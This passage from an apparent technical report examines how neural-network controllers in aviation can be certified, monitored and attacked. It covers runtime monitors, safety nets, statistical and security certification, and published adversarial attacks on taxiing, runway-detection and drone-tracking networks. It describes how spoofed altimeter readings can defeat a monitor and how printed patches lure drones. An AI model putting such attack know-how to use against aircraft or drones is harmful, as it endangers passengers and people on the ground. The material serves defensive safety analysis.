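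Henzinger and colleagues simulated one satellite approaching another, with a new command every 100 milliseconds. For one eight-layer barrier function, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

The number of warnings can depend heavily on how far ahead the monitor looks. For a 16-layer function that the verifier had shown to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated flights when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead gives the backup more time, but it also triggers warnings on flights that might never have reached the faulty region. Henzinger and colleagues concede that a vehicle already near the edge of the safe set may leave it before the backup can act. Checks also take longer near the edge, where less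 time is available.

### Safety nets

A collision-avoidance system is especially hard to back up because it is already the last resort. A backup for the ACAS Xu networks would have to avoid collisions at least as well as they do, and the obvious candidate, the lookup table, was too large to install. A safety net avoids storing the whole table by keeping only the entries that the network gets wrong.

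In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built safety nets for two simplified, openly available relatives of the ACAS X systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran each trained network on every grid point of its table and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
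|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Together, a network and its net agree with the table at every grid point. A poor network makes the net larger but does not affect this agreement. The DLR researchers argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalisation without a statistical bound, because every grid point has been tested.

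The saving in memory is less convincing. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, but their systems are much smaller than the real ones. The turning system, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than either safety net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list but not by orders of magnitude.

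The guarantee also covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, and the 41 values for each angle are 9 degrees apart on average. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points. For model integrity, a safety net is weaker than a separate backup because its corrections match the errors of one set of weights. If someone changes the weights afterwards, the network may make new errors that the safety net has no corrections for.

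### Functions that an override cannot protect

An override can only help if the aircraft has a safe state to go to. A drone can often land or hover, and an aeroplane can circle, but only while its fuel lasts. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a DLR study of cargo drones in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over populated areas. This protects people on the ground, but no one could use it on an aircraft with passengers. ASTM acknowledges that its architecture may not suit every function.

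Perception is difficult to monitor for a different reason. If a camera network places the runway 40 m to the left of its true position, the aircraft will fly a smooth approach to the wrong place without exceeding any limit on speed, bank or sink rate. A detector of abnormal inputs might flag the image as unusual, but only an independent source can show that the position is wrong. A satellite position accurate to 10 m would expose an error of 40 m but not one of 5 m. The aircraft would have little need for the network if the independent source were just as accurate.

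An override can also intervene too often. Jäger and colleagues note that underestimating the range of states from which the backup can recover makes the monitor switch too early, which underuses the better controller. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly pushing the network towards the edge of the safe set. The aircraft would stay safe but might never complete its flight, and a crew that had seen many needless interventions might turn the system off.

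### When the monitor relies on the attacked sensor

The most serious objection is that the monitor may rely on the same sensors as the network. If both use the same altimeter, a single false reading can cause the network to descend too far and also prevent the monitor from detecting the danger.

In the worked example, suppose an attacker makes the altimeter read 30 m too high. The aircraft is still sinking at 20 m/s and still needs 50 m to stop. The result depends on how much margin the designer has added:

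| Monitor acts at a reading of | Margin | Lowest height, correct reading | Lowest height, reading 30 m too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 m | 0 m | Hits the ground at 17 m/s |
| 80 m | 30 m | 30 m | 0 m |
| 100 m | 50 m | 50 m | 20 m |

A margin of 50 m shrinks to 20 m. Without any margin, the pull-up starts so late that the aircraft hits the ground at almost its original sink rate. The barrier filter is no safer, because at a true height of 40 m it reads 70 m and requires a pull-up of only 3.5 m/s² when the aircraft needs the full 5 m/s².

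Supporters of runtime assurance have two replies. The first is to give the monitor independent information. ASTM's input manager compares separately measured quantities using models of how the aircraft behaves. An aircraft sinking at 20 m/s should lose 20 m of altitude each second, so a 30 m jump in the altitude reading would stand out. But an attacker who shifts that reading by an extra half a metre each second reaches the same 30 m in a minute, and the check will miss this if it has to tolerate that much error in the measured sink rate.

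A second altimeter that works on a different principle is a better defence. If the monitor always uses the lower of the two readings, the attacker has to falsify both to hide a descent. However, a fault or an attack that makes either altimeter read too low will cause a needless pull-up.

The other reply is to add a larger margin, but a margin that covers the largest error an attacker can cause could also prevent the aircraft from landing. On an approach with a sink rate of 3 m/s, the same backup needs 2.4 m to stop the descent. With a 30 m margin, the monitor would act at about 32 m and abort every landing. The designer would have to reduce the margin or disable the monitor near the runway, where a false altitude is most dangerous.

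## The case for certifying against attackers separately

A designer who adds a margin for false altimeter readings has to decide how large an error to expect. For ordinary faults, the designer can estimate this from the altimeter's service record. Aviation security engineers argue that no such record exists for attacks, because an attacker chooses the size and timing of the error to do the most harm. They therefore want applicants to make a separate case that the aircraft can withstand deliberate interference.

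### Why attacks have no failure rate

Safety analysis treats failures as accidents that happen at some rate. If two independent navigation channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below even the strictest limit. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If both channels run the same network on the same camera image, one altered image can make both fail, and the second channel gives no protection against it.

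Test hours have a similar limitation. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it gets through T hours without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a ceiling, engineers need enough hours that a system exactly at the ceiling would survive them only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

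| Ceiling per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. A fleet could still show within a year or two that it meets the ceiling for major failures, but not the ceiling for catastrophic ones.

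Neither figure limits what an attacker can do. Suppose a runway-detection network fails only when a particular pattern of marks appears beside the runway, and the pattern occurs by chance once in ten billion flight hours. The network meets the 10⁻⁹ ceiling and has a 74% chance of completing three billion test hours without a failure. But anyone who discovered the pattern and reproduced it beside a runway could mislead every aircraft that used the network there.

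### A proposal for statistical certificates

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a way to certify networks by sampling, which they modelled on aviation's numerical limits on failure probability. An authority would publish an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input changes that the network must tolerate. The developer would then estimate the network's failure probability using RoMA, a sampling tool that Levy and Katz published in 2021, and an extension that averages RoMA's results over many inputs. The network would pass if the upper bound on its failure probability were at most δ.

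The proposal has advantages. It makes the choice of an acceptable risk public and separates that choice from the engineering. The developer can repeat the test after every retraining, and an outside assessor can check it without access to the controller's weights.

As an example, Levy and Perl describe a car's emergency braking system with a δ of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They divide this budget among glare, lens damage and sensor noise:

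w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ δ

where each w is how often the condition occurs and each P is the probability of a failure when it does. They report no measured result for the system.

They point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it. For δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, even with no failures in the sample, it is

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

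At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary for rare events, and a test that counts failures would need only 4.6 billion failure-free samples. That is feasible in a simulator, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulated images are.

The ceiling is also per hour, while the method estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every error counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. The method samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not count errors on unaltered images.

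The budget formula shows why such a certificate cannot cover attacks. Suppose glare is present one ten-thousandth of the time and, while present, causes failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. It contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the budget. If an attacker keeps a bright lamp pointed at the camera, the glare is always present and contributes 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the budget. If the attacker can also choose the most harmful angle, the failure rate under glare rises too.

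Levy and Perl warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and their method would then certify an unsafe system. The method could support a safety case for natural disturbances, at ceilings much looser than 10⁻⁹, but a security case would need different evidence.

### How aircraft security certification works

Aviation already has a security process for conventional systems. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) explains that EASA introduced formal cybersecurity rules for aircraft in 2020. EASA accepts DO-326A for the process and DO-356A for the methods (ED-202A and ED-203A in Europe) as a way to comply. The FAA imposes equivalent conditions on individual projects while it completes a general rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It proposed the rule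 in August 2024, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) expected the final version in the second half of 2026.

These rules concern what regulators call "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". In *AIR7368 Cybersecurity for Propulsion Systems* (2023), SAE International describes compliance as protecting the relevant systems and networks from interactions of this kind that could affect safety. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the process would go roughly like this:

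1. The applicant draws a boundary around the system and lists everything that exchanges data across it, such as data links, maintenance laptops and the equipment that loads software.
2. The applicant identifies the threat conditions, which are the harmful effects an attacker could have on the aircraft. One would be guidance towards a point beside the runway. The applicant rates each by severity, as for an accidental failure.
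3. For each threat condition, the applicant works out the routes by which an attacker could cause it. Someone might, for instance, replace the network's file through a maintenance laptop.
4. The applicant adds security measures that block these routes and assigns each measure a security assurance level.
5. Testers attack the system to look for routes that the analysis missed.

A security assurance level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a security measure, much as levels A to E do for safety. Level 3 is for the more severe threat conditions. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the purpose is to minimise vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental, in the architecture, design, implementation and verification.

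The process does not depend on a measured frequency of attacks, so it avoids the problem with failure rates. But it has no numerical target equivalent to 10⁻⁹. If the testers fail to break in, this shows only that people with their skills, tools and time did not find a way.

### What the process misses in a trained network

In the Aerospace Industries Association's February 2024 paper, specialists from Honeywell, Northrop Grumman and GE Aerospace warned that standards bodies were developing protections against unintentional errors in machine learning but were not considering deliberate attacks. They judged that existing standards may help secure the software on the aircraft but provide no protection against data poisoning. Even a network implemented almost without defects can be compromised if someone has tampered with the data or computers used to train it.

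DO-326A and DO-356A look for unauthorised access to the aircraft's systems, and some attacks on networks need none. A poisoned image can arrive in an ordinary delivery from a data supplier, long before there is an aircraft system to protect. An altered runway scene enters through the camera, which is working as intended. The table applies this reasoning to the main attacks:

| Attack | Route | Does the existing process cover it? |
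|---|---|---|
| Weight tampering | A changed file or memory on the aircraft | Largely, as for other software |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Training data, or the computers used for training | No |
| Adversarial input through a data link | False messages | It covers the link, but not how the network responds |
| Adversarial input through a camera | Objects or markings in the scene | Doubtful, because the attacker needs no electronic access |

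The last case is doubtful partly because regulators usually exclude physical attacks and radio jamming from the definition of an electronic interaction. An applicant and an authority would have to agree whether a sticker or a painted mark falls under the security rules.

The association's own list of threats is also incomplete, since it does not name adversarial inputs. It covers poisoning and attempts to bias a model's outputs, to copy a deployed model to influence later training, and to keep the system from calling the model. The association refers readers to longer lists from Microsoft and the security organisation OWASP. It also notes that no equivalent security standard exists for ground software, such as air traffic management systems.

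The association wanted the first issue of the new machine-learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to include security. It argued that without security guidance, applicants might be unable to show compliance, and authorities could not approve their products. The warning is more credible because the association's members, despite their commercial interest in a clear route to approval, were asking for additional requirements on their own products.

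### How the standards bodies responded

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA that draft 7 of the standard left information security out of scope, despite the association's request. The committee had approved a subgroup on the subject, SG9, only in July 2025, seventeen months after the warning. SG9 was still writing its charter and planned to start by analyzing the gaps.

Before the committee's meeting on 7 December 2026, EUROCAE listed a report called *Assessment of Information Security concerns for the development of AI-based Systems in Aviation*, presumably the subgroup's work. It was still a draft, with the same target date as the standard, 31 December. An assessment of concerns would not give applicants an agreed way to comply, so the first to use ED-324 will probably have to negotiate their security evidence with the authority case by case.

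A different joint committee maintains DO-326A and DO-356A. RTCA and EUROCAE's *EUROCAE WG-72 Meeting #83 / RTCA SC-216 Meeting #74 Joint Plenary* (2026) contains the minutes of its December 2025 meeting. The members were preparing supporting information for DO-356A and planned to start a full revision, DO-356B, afterwards. They discussed modifications to older aircraft, commercial off-the-shelf components, and how security levels relate to safety levels, but the minutes of that discussion do not mention learned components.

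At the same meeting, EASA reported that its proposed AI rules did not yet cover cybersecurity. It was considering how to adapt the security requirements to machine learning, particularly for work on the training data. The Aerospace Industries Association concluded in its annual report that AI in aviation was attracting much interest but "cybersecurity needs more attention".

### What European law requires

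Three sets of European requirements bear on a learned controller, but none yet tells an applicant how to show that the network resists attack.

The first, Part-IS, has applied in full since 22 February 2026. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/014/R* (2025) provides guidance on the two regulations behind it. Regulation 2022/1645 covers companies that design and build aircraft, as well as airports, while Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations, among others. These organisations must run an information security management system to assess and deal with information security risks that could affect aviation safety, detect and respond to incidents, and report serious ones to their authority.

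Part-IS therefore makes an aircraft designer responsible for protecting its training data and weights. This helps against poisoning and tampering, but the duties apply to the organisation, not the product, so a well-protected company can still deliver a network that fails when an attacker places a sticker in its view. A firm that only collects or labels images may hold no aviation approval, in which case Part-IS applies to it only indirectly, through its customer's risk management.

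Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples. But it does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends EASA's founding regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would delay it by up to a year. For aviation, the date when EASA writes the security requirement into its own rules matters more.

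The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *prEN 18282*, to support Article 15. The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. For each main kind of attack, including data poisoning and adversarial inputs, it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and limiting the damage. It also covers poisoning tests, adversarial tests and combined exercises by attack teams. One clause deals with how much testers should assume the attacker knows, which can determine whether a defence looks strong or weak.

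The draft would give EASA a ready-made structure for addressing the questions that DO-356A leaves out. However, its definition of model poisoning concerns pre-trained components used in training, and it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so the aircraft security process would probably have to cover weights altered on board. The draft also allows a provider to use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided the documentation justifies it. CEN-CENELEC also state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

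### Would a separate case duplicate work?

Critics reply that a second case, for security, would repeat much of the first. Records that trace every training image to its source serve both learning assurance and protection against poisoning. A search for adversarial inputs is part of EASA's robustness testing and would also belong in a security case. In a 2026 discussion paper on its approach to AI, EASA recommends that its themes "are considered together, rather than as separate checklists".

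The current system already duplicates some security work. In minutes from RTCA and EUROCAE, EASA acknowledges that suppliers of separately approved equipment find it difficult to get credit for security measures, because many of the objectives apply to the whole aircraft. A company that sells a learned component could therefore do security work that the aircraft manufacturer then repeats. The FAA Cybersecurity ARC, an advisory committee, warns in *Cybersecurity ARC Recommendation International Cybersecurity WGs* that regulatory differences between countries also create duplication and may even weaken safety and security.

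This is a good argument for sharing evidence, and security specialists largely accept it. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for the machine-learning standard to include security guidance, rather than leaving it to a separate document, and for the committees to coordinate. Another joint group is writing a report on how safety and security work affect each other. Authorities can also match their requirements to the risk. According to the association's annual report, EASA planned to let applicants ignore cybersecurity threats as a cause of malfunction for the smallest class of aeroplanes when flown by sight.

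The safety and security cases need to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If a search finds one adversarial image that natural conditions would almost never produce, a safety assessor can reasonably treat it as negligible, but a security assessor has to ask whether someone could produce it on purpose. A single combined case would have to address both natural occurrence and deliberate attack explicitly, or assessors could overlook an attack because the image is unlikely to occur naturally.

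### Is access to aircraft controlled well enough?

The other reply is that attackers cannot easily reach an aircraft, its software or its maintenance equipment. This argument is strongest for weight tampering, which requires access to a file or a computer. It is weaker for data poisoning, since suppliers may collect the data far from any airport. It is weakest for adversarial inputs, which an attacker can create by placing something in the camera's view.

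Access is controlled unevenly, even where it matters. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) puts the compliance rate in its aviation security inspections at around 80%, stable since 2010. Inspectors listed access control, cyber security and aircraft security searches among the areas to improve. The rate does not measure successful intrusions, and the inspections do not specifically test how well flight software is protected. The minutes of RTCA and EUROCAE are more directly relevant. In them, airlines complain that they struggle to secure their ground support equipment and information systems, citing weak access control and vulnerabilities in products near the end of their life.

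Attackers also target suppliers. The European Commission counts about 9,200 reported cyber incidents across aviation worldwide in 2025. In one of them, an attack on Collins Aerospace's MUSE system forced several major European airports back to manual processing. The reported effects were queues, delays and cancellations. The incident therefore provides little evidence about the security of avionics, but it shows that attackers can disrupt an established aviation supplier's systems.

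The Commission adds that attackers' use of AI is increasingly apparent, but it does not measure how much easier this has made attacks. Two developers and an AI coding agent built the verifier vibecheck quickly, which is indirect evidence that attacks have become easier, because a verifier looks for the same counterexamples that an attacker wants to find. An attacker would still need the weights or a good substitute network, and a way to present the input to the aircraft, but would need less specialist expertise than before.

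Security assessments that rely on how difficult an attack is can therefore go out of date. The committee behind DO-356A debated this problem for airlines in December 2025. Draft guidance rated the likelihood of a threat by attackers' present capability and left out technological progress, mainly because airlines must repeat the assessment every six months. A network approved with a new aircraft type, however, could stay in service for decades. If its approval rests on an attack being too difficult or expensive, someone must keep checking that this remains true and have the authority to restrict the network if it does not.

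## Whether adversarial inputs can be ruled out

If an applicant could show that no adversarial input exists, it would not have to argue about how skilled or well funded an attacker might be. Verifiers can show this over wide regions of the input space for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each. For networks that read camera images, researchers disagree about whether anyone can state a requirement for an image precisely enough to prove it. They also disagree about whether attacks that work on stored images still work in flight, where distance, angle and light keep changing.

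### Why small changes can have large effects

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem to the number of inputs. Take a unit that multiplies each brightness value in an image by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

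For a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, with weights of size 0.01, an attacker who changes each pixel by one grey level in 255 can raise the weighted sum by about 1.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.008, or 200 times less. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so tests with random noise reveal little about what an attacker could do to a large image. A ReLU network is not linear as a whole, but it behaves linearly until some unit switches on or off, so the effect can build up through many layers.

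Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs slightly so that an existing network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the photographs with those classes. Most of the labels looked plainly wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class, even though people do not notice them.

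The two explanations are compatible, but the second is a bigger problem for learning assurance. If fragile patterns are useful for prediction throughout the data, a complete and representative data set contains them, and a network trained on it can improve its accuracy by relying on them.

### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, an attack program looks for the most harmful change to each training example, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights θ to reduce the resulting error:

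minimise over θ the average of max { loss(N_θ(x + η), y) : ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here y is the correct label and η is the change. EASA's suggestion that engineers find adversarial cases and add them to the training data is a simple version of adversarial training. Adversarial training reduces only the worst error that the attack program finds, so it provides no guarantee. Certified training instead reduces a proven upper bound on the error.

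The public leaderboard RobustBench tests most networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and invites researchers to submit stronger ones. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) set a record of 73.71% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.68% on unaltered photographs. Its network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, but the attacks still made it misclassify about a fifth of the photographs it had classified correctly.

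The certified network described by Ladner and colleagues had an accuracy of 57.2% on unaltered photographs, but its proven accuracy under changes of the same size was only 35.5%. An applicant therefore has to choose between a fairly accurate network that resists known attacks and a much less accurate one with a proof of robustness.

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to runway images. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* reports good resistance to attacks on synthetic and real images.

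### Steering a simulated aircraft off a taxiway

TaxiNet is a Boeing research system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and an ordinary control rule turns these estimates into a steering command.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a small network for the same task and tested it in a flight simulator. They shrank each camera image to 8 by 16 grey values. In 400 runs without interference, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

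A search program then searched for sequences of altered images that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline and off the taxiway. For each image, the verifier Marabou found the change of a given size that would move the rudder command furthest in either direction, so the program had to choose only a direction and a size instead of 128 separate values.

| Largest change to any value (scale 0 to 1) | Method | Result |
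|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | Verifier and search | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Verifier and search | Off the taxiway after 26 images |
| 0.035 | Verifier and search | Off the taxiway after 21 images |
| 0.040 | Verifier and search | Off the taxiway after 11 images |
| 0.035 | Best of 5,000 random changes per image | Never more than 5 m from the centreline |

The smallest successful change is about seven grey levels out of 255. The attack lasted 26 seconds, with the camera taking one picture a second. At a change of 0.035, pushing the aircraft steadily in one direction was not enough, but the search found that the attack could turn the aircraft right and then swing it sharply left. A robustness check on single images would not reveal that sequence.

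From some starting points, the same attack pushed the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway. In those runs, the aircraft had crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Engineers could respond to this weakness by adding training images of such gaps. But the search did not cover every possible sequence, so finding no failure at 0.027 does not prove that none is possible. The test was also run only in simulation, where the attacker altered the reduced image directly. On a real aircraft, this would require access to the camera's data or a way to change the scene in step with the aircraft's movement.

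*SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet with strong random noise instead of an attacker. From 381 simulated runs, it concluded that an aircraft starting 5 metres off the centreline had less than the required 90% probability of getting within 1 metre of it over 100 metres of taxiing. Strong enough noise can therefore be a problem even when no attacker searches for the worst case.

### False observations in reinforcement learning

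Julian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find their attacks, and controllers that learned by reinforcement are open to the same method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out the theory in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The vehicle is in state s, but the controller π receives a false observation ν(s) within ε of it. The attacker cannot move the vehicle directly and tries to make the total reward as small as possible:

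minimise over ν the expected total of R(s_t, π(ν(s_t))), with ‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε for every s

Once the controller is frozen, finding adversarial inputs is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the attacker as the learner. An attacker who can simulate the vehicle can therefore train against it. The certification rule that weights must stay fixed in service makes this easier, because the controller does not change while the attacker learns.

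Defending against adversarial inputs is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some problems, no controller that reacts only to the current observation is best from every starting state. In practice, they penalise the controller during training if its command changes much within the allowed range of observations. This helped in simulated robots and video games, but they did not test it in flight. The penalty requires a value for ε, the size of the allowed range, which is easier to choose for a measured speed than for a picture.

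### Attacks on flying drones

Some attacks have been tested in flight, but only against small drones. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting a printed pattern on one drone to mislead another, and tested the idea on recorded images, with the attackers knowing the network's weights. The target drone's network locates a person in a greyscale picture of 160 by 96 pixels so that the drone can follow them.

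In a second study, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), one drone tried to pull another onto a path that curved up to half a metre to either side. The victim's average distance from that path was 0.57 metres when it followed a person with no attacker present, 0.47 when only the attacker was present, and 0.34 with both. These differences are small given that the distances varied by more than 0.2 metres within each test, and Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of the best result to where the person happened to walk. The flights show that a printed pattern can distract a drone from the person it is following, but they are weaker evidence for the "full control" that the researchers set out to achieve.

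In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked three commercially available drone models in ten flights each, without knowing how the manufacturers' software worked. These drones follow a person by keeping the box drawn around that person the same size in the camera image. If a pattern on an umbrella makes the box shrink, the drone behaves as if the person were moving away and flies closer.

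| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

The distances correspond to the range of a net gun, the range of a known attack on cameras, and a collision. The attack succeeded in six of only ten flights, so its true success rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%, but it clearly works in real flight.

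Other results in the study are weaker than they look. Xie and colleagues reported that, when they knew the tracking network, every test with their best design ended within half a metre. But in those tests a person carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size. The test distances began at 6 metres, so some runs also met the 9-metre criterion before the attack started.

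Only one of the patterns deceived the commercial drones, and it resembles a standing person. A tracker that locks onto a small picture of a person is making an ordinary mistake, because it judges distance by apparent size. This matters for certification because a proof that tiny pixel changes never alter the tracker's bounding box would not prevent the mistake, but a sensor that measures distance directly might.

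### From a drone to a runway

The camera on an airliner on approach views the runway from kilometres away, and a printed pattern has no effect unless it covers enough pixels in the image. *AdROD* (2026) measured how distance changes the effect of a printed patch on a stop sign, using a camera on a vehicle approaching the sign on a private road. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It succeeded 78% of the time between 12 and 8 metres and every time between 8 and 4, then fell to 46% at closer range, where its designers had optimised it less.

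How much of an attacker's pattern the network receives during an approach depends heavily on the camera. With a 60-degree field of view and an image 256 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 9 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres, so a large sign would barely register. With an image 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.6 metres. A sharper camera helps the network find the runway, but it also captures more detail in the attacker's pattern.

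Changing viewpoints also make attacks harder. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists distance, large changes of scale, viewing angle and weather among the reasons patches seen from the air are harder to design than those at ground level. In the simulations of *ALLUDE* (2026), attacks succeeded less often as the camera's path became more varied, but nine kinds of weather made no difference. Varied viewpoints protect landing aircraft less than drones, which may approach an object from any side. Landing aircraft follow nearly the same path every time, so an attacker can prepare for a narrow range of views.

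The most recent evidence on runway detection comes from Airbus. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a network that finds the four corners of a runway, from which a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position. They digitally altered the camera's roll angle and the contrast in 100 images from LARD, a public collection of runway pictures taken during landing approaches. A roll turns the picture without moving the aircraft, so a correct system would report the same position.

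A position error of more than 1,000 metres, or a missed runway, counted as a failure. With up to 10 degrees of roll and moderate contrast changes, the search program pushed the median error past that limit within two seconds of computing per image. Under the most extreme settings, the system failed on almost every image. At distances below 2,600 metres, allowing up to about 15 degrees of roll was enough to make it fail on 90% of images.

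These results reflect the network's weakness more than any threat from attackers. Even on unaltered images, the median error was about 200 metres, far too much for a landing, and an attacker on the ground cannot roll the aircraft. The more important finding is that the gradient-based attack at the core of AutoAttack did no better than random sampling, and often did worse, because the error has many local peaks where the attack gets stuck. An applicant who tested only with that standard method would overestimate the network's robustness to ordinary banking.

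Theau and Ducoffe overstate their result when they describe the angles at which no attack succeeded as a zone of guaranteed robustness. Their program is certain to find the worst case only if it runs indefinitely and the error varies smoothly, but the error jumps when the network fails to detect the runway at all.

### No formula for a runway

All these tests looked for failures. Proving that none exist requires an exact description of the inputs, which is hard to give for camera images. Engineers can specify where the aircraft will be. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does this for landing with ranges for six parameters, which together describe a cone around the normal approach. It states the remaining conditions in words, as distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway and clear daylight, and no formula determines which combinations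 of pixel values satisfy them.

Researchers therefore usually start from a picture with a known label and require the output to stay acceptable for every picture within some pixel distance. This is precise enough for a proof, but pixel distance does not match what people see or what attackers do. Brightening a whole colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 10 grey levels looks trivial, but the squared differences over all 150,528 values add up to a large total. Painting out one runway marking may matter far more but produce a smaller total.

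The regions can also contain images that no longer show the original object, which makes the original label wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that, for this reason, human accuracy would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255. A network that fully satisfied the requirement would have to give some answers that people would consider wrong.

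Supporters of pixel-distance proofs can reply that a network that fails under an invisible change has a real defect, whatever the attacker's method. That is a good reason to require such proofs as a minimum, but passing does not show that a network is safe from an attacker who alters the physical scene with paint.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact verifiers scale poorly to large image networks, but randomised smoothing works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the standard form. The system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the network on each one, and returns the most frequent answer.

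Suppose the network gives answer A on a fraction p of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the original picture by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Even in the worst case, the fraction that gives A falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Answer A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so the smoothed answer cannot change within the radius

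R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

If the runner-up's probability q is known separately, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee allows the following:

| Change | Largest amount covered |
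|---|---|
| Every value in the picture | 0.76 grey levels |
| A patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 3.4 grey levels |
| One colour value in one pixel | The full range |

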